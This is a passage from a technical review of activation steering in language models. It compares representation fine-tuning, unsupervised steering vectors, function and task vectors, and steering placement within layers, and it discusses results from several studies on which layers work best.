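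Representation fine-tuning, introduced in 2024 by a group that included Wu and Arora of *AxBench*, edits the residual stream itself. Its best-known version is

h' = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

The rows of R are a few orthogonal unit vectors, and Rh is the residual stream's current position along them. The trained terms Wh + b give the target position. A token already at its target position hardly changes, which a constant steering vector can't guarantee. Steering with a constant vector is the special case W = R, where the formula becomes h + Rᵀb.

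The researchers usually edited only a few tokens at the beginning and end of the prompt. They also chose the layers by search and often edited many at once, so their results don't show how well editing a single early layer works.

Both methods need examples of the desired output. The unsupervised steering vectors that Mack and Turner described in 2024, in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, don't. Their method adds a vector of fixed length R at an early layer and trains it to change the activations at a later layer as much as possible. In its simplest form, this is

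maximize over v, with ‖v‖ = R: Σ ‖h_later(with v) − h_later(without v)‖²

The user then reads the text to learn what the vector does. Sinii and colleagues cite this work among examples of added vectors that bring out latent behaviours, such as step-by-step reasoning.

The early injection is deliberate here, so that the layers in between can turn an arbitrary push into a recognizable behaviour. But the objective rewards any large change, including gibberish, so the user has to prevent gibberish by choosing a suitable vector length R. Training the mathematics vectors did discourage gibberish, because their reward depended on correct answers.

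### Function vectors and task vectors

A language model can often infer a task from a few examples in its prompt, such as "hot → cold, big → small, fast →". Two methods try to compress such examples into a vector and then use it on a prompt without examples:

- *Task vectors*, introduced by Hendel, Geva and Globerson in 2023, are residual stream vectors recorded at one layer while the model processes the examples. In the new prompt, the task vector replaces the residual stream at the same layer.
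- *Function vectors*, introduced by Todd and colleagues in work published in 2024, are sums of attention outputs. For each attention head, the researchers average its output over many prompts with examples. They keep the heads that do most to restore the correct answer when the examples in the prompt are scrambled, add up their averages, and add the result to the residual stream.

One formula covers both:

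h ← αh + λv

For task vectors, α = 0 and λ = 1. For function vectors α = 1, and λ is the steering strength.

A function vector sums the outputs of attention heads that can come from many layers, and the user adds that sum at just one layer. Function vectors therefore come close to an experiment that could separate the effects of recording a vector early from those of injecting it early. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original studies found both kinds of vector work across groups of early and middle layers. If a function vector added at an early layer includes heads from later layers, it carries information that the model has not yet computed at the injection layer. The success of such vectors would suggest that early layers can use this information when a user supplies it.

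These findings don't apply to every model. Da Silva and colleagues tested both methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The 11 tasks included finding antonyms, forming the past tense, naming capitals and translating single words. For each combination of model and task, they searched all layers and compared the best result with the accuracy the same model achieved with five examples in the prompt. The table gives the share of combinations that reached a certain percentage of that accuracy:

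| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | At least 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, best settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

Even with the best layer, strength and number of heads, function vectors failed to reach half of the five-example accuracy in about a quarter of the combinations. The best layer varied widely across models and tasks. For task vectors, accuracy at the best layer was often far above the average over all layers, so a method that works can appear to fail when applied at the wrong layer.

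The strength of the vector also mattered. A function vector built from a few heads can have a much smaller norm than the residual stream, so Da Silva and colleagues tried strengths from 0.5 to 64. Some models worked at the default strength of 1, but many needed a different value. The number of heads needed also varied. On the task of naming capitals, GPT-J came close to its best accuracy with 2 of its 448 heads. In Mistral 7B v0.3, the vector had no useful effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512.

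Da Silva and colleagues looked for a cause in the models' size, attention type, activation function and other design choices, but found no clear pattern. On average, chat models responded better to function vectors than their base versions did, but with task vectors they usually did no better and often did worse.

Two smaller studies also disagree about the depth at which task information appears. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) contrasts the early layers reported by Hendel and colleagues with its own results from models trained from scratch. In three-layer models, the task vector consistently appeared in the second-to-last layer, while in deeper models the task information was spread over several layers. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) finds the clearest task information at mid-depth. Its tentative explanation is that the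 early layers are still collecting statistics from the examples. This would limit task vectors recorded at early layers, but not necessarily vectors trained at those layers or assembled from later heads.

These results don't show whether the text would be fluent. Da Silva and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the model's most probable next token was correct, so the model never had to write a full sentence. Task vectors would be a particularly poor guide to fluency because they overwrite the residual stream instead of adding to it.

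### Steering before or after the MLP

The place within a layer can matter as much as the layer's number. In a small, informal set of experiments from 2026, researchers steered Llama and Gemma models between attention and the MLP. This resembles what happens when a user puts examples in the prompt. The examples C affect the current token's stream h only through attention, so they change the MLP's input by

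Δ = Attention(C, h) − Attention(h)

A vector equal to Δ, added to the output of attention, has the same effect on the MLP as the examples themselves.

The researchers used a nearly ideal steering vector, the difference between a fine-tuned model's activation and the original model's activation at the same place. They measured how much closer steering brought the original model's next-token probabilities to the fine-tuned model's. They tested this on the first five tokens of the answer to multiple-choice questions from Winogrande, a set of pronoun puzzles.

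Steering affected Llama at many layers, especially the middle ones. It affected Gemma at layer 0 but hardly at all at later layers. When the researchers added the vector after the MLP instead, steering also affected Gemma's later layers, most clearly the middle ones, so Gemma was not generally resistant to steering.

Steering Gemma at this particular place works well only at an early layer, contrary to the usual advice. The reason is unclear. The researchers suspected the activation function inside the MLP, which differs between the two models, but the terms through which it should weaken the vector had similar sizes in both. Normalization and the structure of the MLP's weights remain possible causes. The experiments also did not test whether steering damages the text, since they compared only the probabilities of a few tokens in a fixed answer format.

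### The Gemma 2 base models that seemed to prefer early layers

One result at early layers only appears to be a success. In *From Geometry to Behavior*, Xu (2026) steered models towards explaining things by analogy. The steering vector was the mean difference between activations on prompts that asked for an analogy and prompts that asked for a technical explanation. Xu added it at every token and tested each layer of seven base models and their instruction-tuned versions. A judge model rated the quality of the analogy, the fluency and the relevance to the question from 1 to 5, and the overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings.

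In all three Gemma 2 base models, the best layer was in the first quarter:

| Model | Layers | Best layer, base | Score | Best layer, instruction-tuned | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | 2 | 1.38 | 9 | 3.52 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | 5 | 1.36 | 18 | 3.90 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 46 | 0 | 1.88 | 16 | 3.87 |

The base models scored low at every layer (the lowest possible score is 1), and layers 2, 5 and 0 are the highest points on nearly flat curves. With dozens of layers, several strengths and only 100 test prompts, a layer could easily rank first by chance.

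The overall score is also a poor measure for these models. Without instruction tuning, they don't reliably answer questions, and their rating for relevance was about 1.2 whatever Xu did. Even a perfectly fluent text with a perfect analogy would then score only

3 / (1/5 + 1/5 + 1/1.2) ≈ 2.4

Xu concludes that the analogy direction exists in the base models but has little influence on what they write until instruction tuning connects it to the output. The change in next-token probabilities supports this for Gemma 2 9B. Measured as Kullback–Leibler divergence, it stayed at or below 0.018 at every layer of the base model, compared with 0.094 at the best layer of the instruction-tuned one. This points to unchanged behaviour rather than damaged text. (The paper's discussion section describes the divergence in the Gemma base models as high, which contradicts these figures.)

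Qwen2.5 base models, which had seen instruction data during their original training, scored between 2.57 and 3.05. Their best layers were all past the middle. The best layers in the instruction-tuned models were about 34% to 64% of the way through the network, so none were in the first quarter.

Xu measured fluency separately, but the published ratings cover only the instruction-tuned models at their best layers. In Gemma 2 9B, steering at layer 18 raised the rating for analogies from 2.74 to 3.53 and the rating for fluency from 3.96 to 4.31. At strengths of 1.5 and above, all the ratings fell. At strength 2, an early version of the vector made the model keep repeating the word "imagine", because about 10% of the vector's length lay along that word's output direction. Removing this component shortened the vector by at most 5% and prevented most of the repetition. At least in this case, the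 repetition had more to do with that component than with the layer where Xu added the vector.
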